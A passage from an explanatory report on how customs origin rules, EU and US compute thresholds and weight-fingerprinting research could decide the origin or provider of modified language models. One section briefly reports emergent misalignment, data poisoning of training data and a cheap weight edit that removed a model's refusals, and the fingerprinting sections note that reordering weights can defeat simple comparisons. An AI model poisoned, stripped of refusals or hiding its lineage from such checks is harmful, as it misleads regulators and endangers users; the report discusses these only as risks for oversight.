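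Tariff-shift rules are still attractive because a developer who knows the headings can check before starting work whether it will change a model's origin. But most of the argument about origin would then happen while officials draft the headings, and companies would lobby over them. The codes for flour and bread existed before anyone used them to determine origin, whereas the drafters of a code for models would know which companies each heading would help.

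The headings would also go out of date. Developers increasingly put instructions and worked answers into the later stages of pretraining, so the boundary between M3 and M4 is already vague. Customs could revise the list every few years, as it does for goods, but it would then have to choose between keeping old results and following new practice.

### How much of the price comes from local work

A value-content rule avoids headings and uses a percentage, the regional value content (RVC):

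RVC = (transaction value − value of non-originating materials) ÷ transaction value × 100

Transaction value is what the buyer pays for the finished product. Non-originating materials come from outside the country or trade bloc. If a factory sells a chair for $100 and uses $35 of foreign wood to make it, the chair's regional value content is 65%.

USMCA uses this formula in a case much like that of a modified model. When a good and its foreign materials share a heading, no tariff shift is possible. The good can then qualify with a regional value content of at least 60%, or at least 50% under a second method based on the producer's net cost (White & Case, 2019). If every trained model had the same heading, the tuned model would have to pass this kind of test.

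It would pass easily. Global Affairs Canada gives the treaty's definition of transaction value as "the price actually paid or payable" for a good or material. The developer in Y paid nothing for the base, so if it sells the tuned model for $6 million, the calculation is:

(6 − 0) ÷ 6 × 100 = 100%

The usual formula assigns no value to the base, the most valuable part of an open-weight model, because its developer gave it away. The score would therefore be 100% at any price and after any amount of tuning, even for a company that only renamed the base.

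One possible correction is to value the base at what it would cost to replace. Training it would take about 2 million hours on the chip described earlier, or $5.5 million at $2.75 an hour. Suppose tuning costs $0.5 million, nearly all of it for data, staff and testing, and the finished model sells for the combined cost of $6 million. Then:

(6 − 5.5) ÷ 6 × 100 ≈ 8%

The same model scores either 100% or 8%, depending on how officials value a free download. Customs law has methods for valuing goods that nobody sold, but they do not clearly settle which value to use. Officials first consider the price of identical or similar goods, which for an open-weight model would often be zero as well. A later method uses the cost of production, which would give a value of about $5.5 million.

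The table shows the results for all four models, assuming each sells for what it cost to make. The figures for the retrained and distilled models include only computing costs, at the same hourly price.

| Model | Free inputs valued at zero | Inputs valued at replacement cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 100% | 8% |
| Retrained | 100% | 29% |
| Merged, in Y | 100% | 8% |
| Distilled | 100% | 43% if someone in X generates the text, 100% if the developer does so in Y |

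Replacement cost separates the retrained model from the tuned one, which hardly any of the laws or tariff rules do. By this measure, all the descendants also fall well short of 60%. The result for the distilled model is less sensible. Generating its 2 trillion tokens of training text costs about $244,000 and training on them costs about $183,000, so the model's origin could depend on whether the developer bought the text from a company in X or generated it at home with the downloaded base.

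Replacement cost falls as training becomes more efficient, so a model's score can rise while its weights stay the same. If another developer could train an equivalent base for $1 million next year, the tuned model would score 33%. Officials would also have to decide whether to count failed experiments and salaries, which might cost more than the final training run.

The transaction value is just as awkward. If a hospital group paid $20 million for the tuned model because it was good at radiology, the score would be 73% even with the base valued at $5.5 million. That may be fair, since the developer in Y created something worth far more than it cost. But many companies sell access to a model by subscription and never price the model itself. If the developer gives the tuned model away, the transaction value is zero and the score is undefined.

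Peterson raises related complaints about goods. He considers any threshold arbitrary and points out that companies dislike opening their books to customs officials. He also notes that the special rules countries wrote to value software for duties are little help in working out what software contributed to another product.

Some agreements treat a component, or intermediate material, as entirely local once it has met their origin rule. Trade lawyers call this roll-up. If the base were priced at zero, roll-up would make the tuned model count as wholly from Y, and the next company to build on it could ignore the base. Roll-up saves work for a car manufacturer with thousands of parts, but in a long chain of models it would quickly drop the original model from the origin calculation.

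### Rules that require a particular process

Process rules avoid these valuation problems by specifying which production step determines origin. Under USMCA's yarn-forward rules, most clothing qualifies for duty-free treatment only if producers in the three countries spin the yarn, make the fabric and sew the garment. For many chemicals, Part 102 assigns a product to "the country in which the reaction occurred", and it defines a reaction as a process that breaks chemical bonds and forms new ones. Several trade agreements also let mixing determine origin if the producer blends materials to a set specification and the blend differs from its ingredients in relevant properties.

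Peterson sees objectivity and predictability as the strengths of process rules, at least where people agree on what the named step is, as chemists do with reactions. The obvious equivalent for models is to require that pretraining happen in the country claiming origin.

The results match those for treating pretraining as the software build. Only the distilled model clearly passes in Y. The retrained model is again uncertain, because the rule could require either some or all of the pretraining to happen there. A strict version, modelled on yarn-forward, would require every step from the random initial weights onwards to happen in Y. The retrained model would then fail. South Korea's ministry applied much the same standard when it rejected Naver Cloud's entry over a component from Qwen.

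A rule that bases origin on an early production step can produce odd results. For bedding and some other textile products, US law generally assigns origin to the country that made the fabric. Peterson describes a $200 down comforter made from $5 of fabric. Country A weaves the fabric, a factory in B sews the shell and another in C fills it with down, but under the rule the comforter's country of origin is A. A court still upheld the rule as reasonable.

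A pretraining rule would usually be easier to defend because pretraining accounts for nearly all the compute behind a model like the tuned one. Composer 2 is closer to the comforter because, if Cursor's figure is right, Moonshot's base accounts for only a quarter of the compute, yet a strict pretraining rule would still classify the model as Chinese.

Textile negotiators sometimes require local fibre as well as local yarn. For models, the equivalent of fibre is training data. A rule requiring local training data would exclude the distilled model if a company in X generated its training text. It would also exclude almost every other model, since developers collect pretraining text from websites worldwide.

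The chemical rules suggest much looser standards. Any training changes a model's weights, just as any reaction changes chemical bonds, so a literal translation of the reaction rule would give a model a new origin after an afternoon of fine-tuning. A mixing rule could do the same for a merged model if its developer had planned the blend and could show that it did something neither parent model could. Drafters could therefore let almost any modification confer origin by choosing the right process.

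"Here" is also harder to define for pretraining than for weaving. A loom is in one place, but a company can run one training job on computers in several countries. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated the training of a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. Even if an American company trained a model entirely in one rented building in Norway, the rule would make the model Norwegian. A government trying to attract data centres may want that result, but a buyer could not learn from the model's origin who chose the data or controls the company.

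### Minor operations and small foreign inputs

Trade rules usually list operations too minor to confer origin, even if they change the product's classification. Under Part 102, a change in end use, taking a product apart, simple repacking, or dilution that doesn't materially alter the substance does not by itself meet the tariff-shift requirement. For chemicals, separating one component from a mixture is not enough unless that component also undergoes a reaction.

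Most of these have close counterparts for models. Converting weights to another file format is repacking. Giving a model new standing instructions without changing its weights is a change in end use. Pruning resembles taking a product apart, and averaging two nearly identical descendants of one base is a kind of dilution. Quantisation should also be on the list, to stop the cloud company in W from claiming all four models.

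The rules need a separate entry for adapters. Customs officials classify an unassembled product as if it were assembled, so a flat-pack table counts as a table. Likewise, a base model and an adapter that a company ships as two files are one finished model, and a customer who merges them does not create a new one. Training the adapter can create a new model, because that is where the developer did the work.

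Lists like this are easy to enforce and would probably prevent the worst abuses of a tariff-shift rule, but they cover only techniques that somebody has thought of. Removing a model's refusals by editing its weights was not a common technique when developers began sharing open models, so a list written then would not have included it.

Tolerance rules can keep a product from losing its origin over small foreign inputs, such as a few buttons on a jacket. Part 102 generally disregards foreign materials that fail to make the required tariff shift if they are worth no more than 7% of the finished product, and USMCA generally allows 10%.

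A tolerance based on value would be useless for open-weight models because a free base accounts for 0% of the price, so the whole base would fall within the tolerance. A tolerance based on the number of weights would work better. The borrowed vocabulary table in the earlier example made up about 0.2% of its network, which is below any reasonable limit. An image-processing component with 600 million weights would make up just under 2% of a 32-billion-parameter model, so a 7% limit would allow it too.

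That would be much more lenient than South Korea's approach, and arguably fairer to a developer who trained everything else from scratch. But if every image passes through that 2%, a flaw in it could affect the model's handling of all of them. A government worried about security might therefore allow a tolerance for a "made in" label but none for military use.

### Partner countries and attempts to avoid the rules

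Cumulation lets producers in a trade bloc treat one another's materials and work as their own. A car part from Mexico counts towards the USMCA origin of a car assembled in Canada. If Y and Z were partners, the narrow rule's awkward result for the merged model would no longer matter, because the model would come from the bloc. The European and Canadian project that admits only models with European or Canadian lineage does something similar. The African rules apply the same principle to ownership, since shareholders from several member states can together make up the required majority.

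Cumulation does not give a model origin in the bloc if its base comes from outside. Measured by replacement cost, the work in Y and Z would together account for $1 million of the merged model's $6.5 million, or 15%. Cumulation would be most useful to allied governments that cannot each afford to train a large model but could share one. They would have to accept that the shared model has no single nationality.

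Anti-circumvention rules apply when companies rearrange production to escape a trade measure. In 2023, the US Commerce Department found that some solar companies were avoiding duties on Chinese panels by finishing them in Southeast Asia. In such cases, the department considers how much a company invested in the other country, whether it did research there, and how much value its work there added.

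The European Union's rule for assembly operations sets numerical thresholds that can be applied to the examples. The EU can extend existing duties to a product if parts from the targeted country make up at least 60% of the value of all its parts, unless the assembler's work adds more than 25% of the manufacturing cost. Investigators must also find that the operation began or grew substantially around the time of the original duties and that it undermines them.

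The base is the only "part" in both the tuned and retrained models, so both exceed the 60% threshold. If the base is valued at replacement cost, tuning adds 8% of the manufacturing cost and retraining adds 29%. The EU could therefore treat the tuned model, but not the retrained one, as an attempt to avoid a restriction on models from X, if the timing fitted. If the base is valued at zero, all of the cost comes from Y, and the EU could not treat either model this way.

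These rules would work best against a developer in X that set up a small office in Y, ran a few hours of tuning there and sold the result as a model from Y. They fit less well when an unrelated company in Y tunes the base model because it is cheap and good. That company may have started long before any restriction, or have no interest in avoiding one, but its model would contain the same weights from X.

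## Compute thresholds for deciding when a new model begins

Unlike most trade rules, a compute threshold is based directly on how much further training a model has received. If a modification uses more than a set number of operations, or more than a set share of the operations used to train the original, the law treats the modified model differently. The European Union uses such a threshold to decide who is responsible for a modified model, and the United States briefly used one to decide which models companies could export.

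### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is roughly whoever develops a broadly capable model and puts it on the European market under its own name. The Act mentions that developers can modify existing models into new ones, but doesn't specify how much modification that takes.

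The European Commission (2025) filled this gap with guidelines in July 2025. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Because the criterion is only indicative, smaller modifications may also count. The Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

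The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed number because the same new data takes more compute to train into a large model than a small one. If a developer trains all the weights, the number of parameters N cancels out:

(6 × N × new tokens) ÷ (6 × N × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

The example base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, or 9.6 × 10^23 operations. Training only an adapter takes about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, because the developer doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights. The developer can therefore train on about 7.5 trillion tokens before reaching the same compute threshold.

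Sometimes a modifier doesn't know the original's compute and cannot estimate it. The Commission then substitutes a third of a fixed figure:

- For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Act presumes that models above 10^25 belong in this class.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

For the example base model, the second figure is 29 times lower than the real threshold, and a modifier would reach it after training on 174 billion tokens. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out how much compute went into the base model. But if its developer keeps the amount secret, customers who modify the model can become providers after far less training.

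The Commission expected few modifications to pass the threshold at first and reserved the right to change its approach. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, began to apply on 27 July 2026, and lists new guidance on general-purpose models among that summer's developments. There is no clear sign that either changed the one-third figure, but a developer close to that threshold should check the newer guidance. Mistakes are now riskier because the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

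### Responsibility without nationality

A provider's duties under the one-third rule are the same wherever it is based, so the rule doesn't determine a model's nationality. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, while the original developer remains responsible for the original model. Two companies can therefore share responsibility for one set of weights, whereas a test of origin usually has to choose between them.

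The outcome also depends on who did the training. The Commission treats everything the original provider does after pretraining begins, including work a contractor does on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer in X trained its own base model on another 6 trillion tokens, it would still have the same model, but a developer in Y who did the same training would become the provider of a modified one. The rule is therefore more a test of when a second company should be responsible for a model than of when the model becomes a new one.

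Below the threshold, it is unclear who is responsible for the changes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider is, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg take a similar view of branding in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, but think a company could avoid responsibility by choosing an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". This approach gives a name more legal weight than customs courts do.

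For open-weight models, the developer in X could end up responsible for a tuned model it has never seen. The developer could require users to report their changes, but Orrick warns that extra licence conditions might disqualify it from the Act's exemptions for open-source models.

### What counts as training compute

The Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For most models, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For models with systemic risk, and for checking whether a model has systemic risk, it counts the cumulative compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

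The cumulative count includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, even data that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It does not have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. This exemption is practical, but a developer could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

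A developer who merges models or starts from existing weights must also include the compute that produced the original weights in the cumulative count. The developer can leave out the compute used to train a distillation teacher, run safety tests or conduct failed experiments.

All four examples and their base are well below 10^25 operations, so the narrower definition applies to them. It is unclear whether that definition includes the extra passes in reinforcement learning. If it does, 3 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would reach the threshold, instead of 5 trillion.

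### The four example models under the one-third rule

| Model | Compute added | Share of the base's compute | Above one third? | Above the fallback figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 3.8 × 10^21 | 0.13% | No | No |
| Retrained | 1.2 × 10^24 | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| Merged | Almost none | About 0% | No | No |
| Distilled | 9.6 × 10^22 | 3.3% | No | Yes, if it is a modification |

The retrained model exceeds the threshold, but not by much. The Commission lets developers estimate compute to within 30%, and an estimate 17% lower would put this model below the threshold. Composer 2 is a clearer case because, if Cursor's figure is right, its retraining used about nine times the threshold.

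The distilled model may not count as a modification, because its developer changed none of the base model's weights, and modifying a model ordinarily means changing the model itself. On that reading, the developer in Y made a new model and the one-third rule does not apply. It would then matter only whether the model is general-purpose, which the Commission presumes above 10^23 operations. The model's 9.6 × 10^22 operations fall just short. Adding the 1.3 × 10^23 operations that generated its training text would put it over the threshold, but the narrower definition excludes them.

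Either way, the developer probably avoids a provider's duties, so long as it knows the base's compute. With 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, the model would have taken 1.4 × 10^23 operations. That would make its developer a provider if the model counts as new, but probably not if it counts as a modification, because those operations are only 5% of the base's compute.

Small changes to the numbers can also reverse the result. The Commission's consultation draft set the general-purpose figure at 10^22, which the distilled model would have passed easily. Hacker and Holweg would not rely on the figure here. They argue that a model distilled from one above the threshold should count as equally general unless there is evidence that it isn't.

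### The American export rule for model weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which created an export category for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The category covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* explains. Exporting them required a licence for every destination, although companies from 18 partner countries qualified for exceptions.

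According to the National Law Review, the American count included both pretraining and later training. A cumulative count like this can give a different answer from a ratio, which the European threshold uses. Suppose a company takes a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25. The addition is 22% of the original compute, too little to pass the European threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the American rule would have applied.

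The bureau did not control published open weights, in line with its general practice. Models derived from them were generally exempt too, even if the new developer kept its version closed, but some that had received additional training were not. An American company could therefore start from a Chinese open-weight model, train it lightly and export the closed result without a 4E091 licence. The exemption applied regardless of who made the base model. Controlling a lightly changed copy would achieve little if anyone could download the original.

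The threshold could also rise, because the category excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A separate provision let approved data-centre operators fine-tune a controlled model outside the partner countries if they used no more than 25% of the original's operations. A 30% modification would have exceeded that limit but not Europe's. The Commission says it expects significant changes above a third, but cites no experiments to support that figure.

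The American rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. AGORA lists the rule as defunct.

### How export law follows technology into foreign goods

American export law can apply to a product that a foreign company makes abroad. Under the minimum-content (*de minimis*) rule, it applies if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of the product's value, or more than 10% for a few embargoed destinations.

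This resembles a value-content rule, but its purpose is the opposite, to determine whether there is enough American content to justify control. The same problem would arise with free base models, although these controls generally don't cover published technology. Closed weights that a foreign company licensed for a large fee could count toward the American content.

The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made, so it can apply to goods with no American parts if a foreign factory made them using certain American technology or equipment. The 2025 framework extended this idea to weights in category 4E091 that a developer had trained abroad on export-controlled chips. If a French company had trained a closed model in Norway with 2 × 10^26 operations on such chips, it would have needed American permission to send the weights to Brazil.

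A note to the rule also covered foreign-produced weights that had been further trained, fine-tuned or quantised. It set no amount of further training that would end American control. This is close to the unlimited descent that the House committees' foreword implies, but the rule based control on the chips and applied only to the largest closed models.

None of the four examples would have come under the rule, since their base model was open and took about 3% of the compute needed for the rule to apply. The idea is still useful because it separates jurisdiction from origin. Had the rule applied, the French model would have been subject to American export law but would still have been French. Several governments can claim control over a model at once, so a buyer would learn little about where it came from if its label named them all.

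### Whether compute measures change

Compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Hacker and Holweg point to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a small dataset causes broad and unexpected bad behaviour. They also mention data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. The edit that stopped Qwen from refusing political questions required almost no training. Companies can also change what a product does without any training compute, by editing its standing instructions or the documents it retrieves.

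A compute threshold can also count a model as new when it has barely changed. A developer could train the base on 5 trillion tokens with adjustments so small that the weights hardly moved. At the prices used earlier, that would cost about $1.8 million. Nobody has a reason to do this under the European rule, because passing the threshold only brings more duties, but companies might pay to do it if the same threshold gave a model a new nationality.

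Several modifications can together exceed the threshold even if none does alone. Suppose three companies in turn each train the example model on 4 trillion more tokens. Each adds 27% of the original compute, for a total of 80%. If each company instead compares its work with the model it received, the shares are 27%, 21% and 17%. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether successive changes count together, even when one company makes them all, and advises companies to keep a running total.

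The Commission's draft dealt with part of this problem by treating a modifier as a provider if its work took a model's combined compute past 10^25 operations. Hacker and Holweg supported this rule because it would stop companies from dividing development among themselves to avoid the strictest duties. The final version's section on modifiers has no equivalent rule.

Better training methods also change what a threshold captures. If a new technique gave the retrained model the same abilities from half as many tokens, its share would fall from 40% to 20%, and the model would no longer pass the threshold. Hacker and Holweg warn that progress in distillation and reinforcement learning may soon make high compute thresholds obsolete. The American exclusion tied to the best published model was one way to keep a threshold current, but officials would have had to agree on which model was best and how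 much compute it would take to match it.

### Predictability and a hybrid test

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before starting work. It requires only estimates of the compute used for the original model and for the modification, and officials don't have to decide whether the model's character has changed. A developer who plans to use 1% or 300% of the original's compute knows whether the result will count as a new model, though errors in the estimates could matter for one who plans to use 40%.

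Hacker and Holweg describe an alternative to compute thresholds that treats every fine-tune as substantial until thorough, expensive testing shows that the model's risks are materially unchanged. They think it fits the AI Act's purpose but would burden small companies that cannot run such tests. They see the Commission's approach as simpler and easier to enforce, but likely to miss dangerous changes that take little compute.

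Under the proposed "compute and consequence scanning" test, a modification is substantial if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute, or if a structured review finds that it creates major risks, however little compute it used. The review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are.

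Under this test, two versions of the tuned model could be classified differently even if both used the same 3.8 × 10^21 operations. The modification would generally be insubstantial if the developer used well-curated industrial data, but the developer would become a provider if it used hate speech. Removing a model's refusals would probably also make the developer a provider if the review found that the model now helped with dangerous requests.

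Judging a modification by whether it makes a model more dangerous is a sensible way to assign responsibility, although it is somewhat less predictable and relies on companies to review their own work honestly. It would be a strange test of origin, because an afternoon of fine-tuning in Y could change the origin of a model from X if it made the model more dangerous, but not if it made the model safer. A compute threshold would be safer as a minimum that a developer had to pass before officials considered whether the model had changed enough to have a new origin.

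## Reading a model's ancestry from its weights

Officials can't apply a compute threshold to a modified model unless they know which model it came from, because the threshold is based on a comparison of the two. Most public models have no documented parent, so researchers have looked for evidence of parentage in the weights, an approach they usually call fingerprinting.

### Why descent leaves a trace

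Training starts from random numbers, and two long lists of random numbers are almost never similar. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, treats each list as an arrow and gives 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. For two random lists of n numbers, the cosine is typically about 1/√n in size, or roughly 0.00001 for 7 billion weights.

Later training adds a change to the existing weights. If the change is at right angles to the original weight vector and a tenth as long, the cosine between the old and new weights is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or 0.995. The change would have to be as long as the original vector to bring the cosine down to 0.71.

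In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues found that descendants of Meta's first LLaMA kept a high cosine similarity with it after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and continued pretraining, while independently trained models scored almost zero. When they fine-tuned a model with a penalty for similarity to its parent, the model's performance quickly deteriorated.

### Features that survive rewriting

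A direct comparison matches weights position by position, but many different weight files can compute the same function. For example, reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's behavior, but it can make the cosine similarity between the original and reordered weights low.

HuRef gets around this by comparing quantities that are the same in all such files. In a transformer's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, two grids of weights called W_Q and W_K affect the attention scores only through their product. If each grid were a single number, changing the pair from 2 and 3 to 4 and 1.5 would change both weights but leave their product at 6, so comparing products would still identify the two networks as the same. HuRef uses three combinations of this kind.

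Later methods extend the idea. *SELF* (2025) builds its fingerprint from the same two grids, which hold more than 15% of the weights in Llama 2 7B. It summarises them by their singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports perfect scores on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, with a computation that takes under 30 seconds on one graphics card.

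A method that makes no errors on one test set can still make them on another. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) ran HuRef's comparison on 27 pairs of unrelated models. Twenty-six pairs scored within 0.1 of zero, but Llama 2 7B and an early 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.38. A tool that reported a match above 0.3 would have wrongly identified those two as related.

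### Comparing what happens inside two models

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares models by their activations, the numbers that a layer produces while it processes a text. Suppose two models process the same 200 texts. For each model, an investigator can make a 200-by-200 table of how similar its activations are for every pair of texts, and then measure how well the two tables agree. The tables are the same size even if the models differ in width, the number of units in a layer, so they can still be compared.

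Bin Adil and Aamir consider REEF the most robust of the published methods, but using it requires running both models on a graphics card. Similar activations are also weaker evidence of descent than similar weights, because unrelated models can learn to group texts in similar ways. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested REEF's agreement measure, though not REEF itself, on small networks. The measure ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 83% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

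### A test of independence

These methods all produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score is suspicious. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead compute a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a match at least as close as the real one if the two models had started from independent random weights.

Their method relies on the arbitrary order of units in a layer. If two models are unrelated, the order in one should be independent of the order in the other. The researchers shuffle the units of one model 99 times, then compare the original and every shuffled copy with the other model. For unrelated models, the original order has one chance in 100 of matching best. If one model descends from the other, each of its units still resembles the unit in the same position in the other, so the original order easily matches best.

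With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1%. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model, checks whether the pairs follow the original order, and combines the evidence from all 32 layers. Zhu and colleagues applied it to all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the architecture of Llama 7B, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Comparing Llama 2 with its descendants gave p-values below about 10^-308, the smallest number the software could represent, while comparing it with four unrelated models gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.88.

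One of those descendants was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training. That additional training equals 37.5% of Llama 2's own, enough to pass the European one-third threshold, yet Llemma's ancestry was still unmistakable from its weights. Outputs would have been unreliable evidence of ancestry in cases like this. Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of some independently trained models did.

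The results also show that a model does not always descend from earlier models of the same brand. Llama 2 showed no relation to Meta's first LLaMA, and Llama 3.1 70B showed none to Llama 2 70B, presumably because Meta started each generation from new random weights.

The test gives exact p-values only when both models have the same architecture, and it fails if someone has reordered the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that matches the two models' units twice, using a different set of activations each time, and checks whether the matchings agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results across 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be.

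As a further check, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them using four tests at each of four points in training. One of the 16 p-values was 0.027, below the common 5% cut-off. Chance alone should produce about one result below that cut-off in 16, so this doesn't count against the method. It does show that a single low p-value is a poor basis for an accusation.

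### Traces of the random start

An untrained network already favours some tokens over others, purely because of its random weights. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these preferences last through training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) explains how to compare them between two models. An investigator averages each model's outputs over many inputs, notes which outputs rank highest, and tests whether the models share more of these preferences than unrelated models would.

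Tong and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing mostly on fine-tuned models, which are the easy case and may give "a false sense of safety". Their own method is better suited to long retraining because it identifies the random weights a model had before any training. But these weights are an odd basis for deciding origin. They reflect nobody's data or skill, and two developers who ran the same public code with the same settings could in principle share them without ever having seen each other's model.

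### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury's method uses a feature of modern networks called a residual connection, which adds each block's output to its input. They multiply the weights at the two ends of a block to get one square grid. Training gives this grid an unusually strong diagonal in related and unrelated models alike, so they subtract the diagonal's average before comparing anything. For example, the diagonal of the grid

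[−5, 1]
[2, −3]

averages −4, and subtracting that leaves

[−1, 1]
[2, 1]

They then take the cosine between the remainders in matching blocks of the two models and average the results. The table gives some of their scores.

| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Small GPT-2-style model and a quantised copy | 0.999 |
| The same, after merging in an adapter | 0.998 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 0.980 |
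| The same, after pruning 30% to 70% of the weights | 0.937 |
| The same, and a distilled student | 0.002 |
| Two independent small models | 0.003 |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0.995 |
| Llama 2 7B and Code Llama | 0.336 |
| Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA, an independent model of the same shape | 0.0004 |

The scores for small models come from 45 pairs of networks with 30 million parameters each, and a separate benchmark had 52 pairs of even simpler networks. The method separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly in both. Ordinary cosine similarity did too, so these tests alone don't show that the new method is better. Its advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the descendants' weights without changing what the networks computed. The new method's scores stayed the same, while ordinary cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal on four well-known public models.

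Thakur and Khoury write that all seven independent models in their Llama 2 study scored below 0.00005, but their table lists 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA. The error makes little difference, since Code Llama's score is about 800 times higher than OpenLLaMA's. It is more worrying that continued pretraining removed two-thirds of Code Llama's match with Llama 2. Llemma was trained further from Code Llama, so it would probably score even lower.

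### Spectral fingerprints

Chen and colleagues wanted to recognise a model's maker as well as its parent. For their main measure, they calculate the overall size of each weight matrix from its singular values and record how that size changes from the first layer to the last. They then correlate the sequences from two models, first stretching them to the same length if the models have different numbers of layers.

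The paper describes more than 110 pairs of models, but half of them are copies with a little random noise added. The original 57 consist of 27 unrelated pairs, 10 pairs of different-sized models from one product series, and 20 pairs that share a base. Every shared-base pair scored at least 0.997 and no other pair scored above 0.93, so the measure clearly separates pairs that share a base from those that don't.

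It is much worse at recognising a model's maker, and its scores are not strong enough evidence to assign a model to a company. A same-series pair scored above an unrelated pair 85% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.62, while two sizes of Llama 2 scored only 0.45. Three of the ten same-series scores also fell sharply under noise, although Chen and colleagues say that these scores hold up. The score for two sizes of Google's Gemma went from 0.62 to 0.03.

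A second measure tracks how far the main directions in each grid have rotated, but it doesn't reliably measure how much a developer changed a model. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,200 examples gave a score of 0.976, and using all 52,000 examples lowered it to 0.889. Compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits per weight, which involves no training, lowered the score to 0.357. A law that used this measure to decide when a model had become new would therefore count compression as a much larger change than training.

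### modelDNA

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA is closer to a tool an official could use. It downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the whole file, takes four kinds of measurement and compares them with a database of 37 base models. In its main test, it compared 13 descendants with eight possible parents and picked the right parent each time. It gave every true match a probability of at least 0.94. It gave the 107 unrelated pairs probabilities of no more than 0.66 and reported no false matches.

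The tool also mislabelled one lightly tuned version of Llama 2 as a quantised copy, because the fine-tuning had barely changed the weights. It recognised the family of a model with a history of merging but missed the merging itself. For SOLAR, which its developer had enlarged from 32 layers to 48, it returned "no match" with a note that the layer counts differed. Bin Adil and Aamir count this as correct behaviour because the tool can't compare models of different depths. A buyer who read only the verdict would wrongly conclude that SOLAR had no parent in the database.

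### Working out what went into a merge

modelDNA samples every model at the same positions, so a merged model's sample is the same weighted average of its parents' samples as the whole model is of its parents. This makes it possible to work backwards to the recipe.

Suppose an investigator has samples of three numbers each from a base model, two of its descendants, and a merge of those descendants in unknown proportions.

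| Model | Sample | Difference from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 50, 20, 80 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Descendant P | 52, 20, 81 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Descendant Q | 50, 24, 79 | 0, 4, −1 |
| Merge | 51.5, 21, 80.5 | 1.5, 1, 0.5 |

Let p and q be the shares of P and Q. The differences give three equations:

2p = 1.5
4q = 1
p − q = 0.5

So p is 0.75 and q is 0.25. These values also satisfy the last equation, since 0.75 − 0.25 is 0.5. The shares add up to 1, so the base's share is 0.

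Subtracting the base is essential because the raw samples of P and Q are almost identical, so a small error could change the answer a lot. After subtraction, they point in quite different directions. A real sample has about 500,000 numbers and some noise, so the tool finds the shares that leave the smallest overall error.

Bin Adil and Aamir checked this against merges with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, the published shares of three parents were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For another merge, in which the proportions varied from layer to layer, the recovered shares for the attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the published values.

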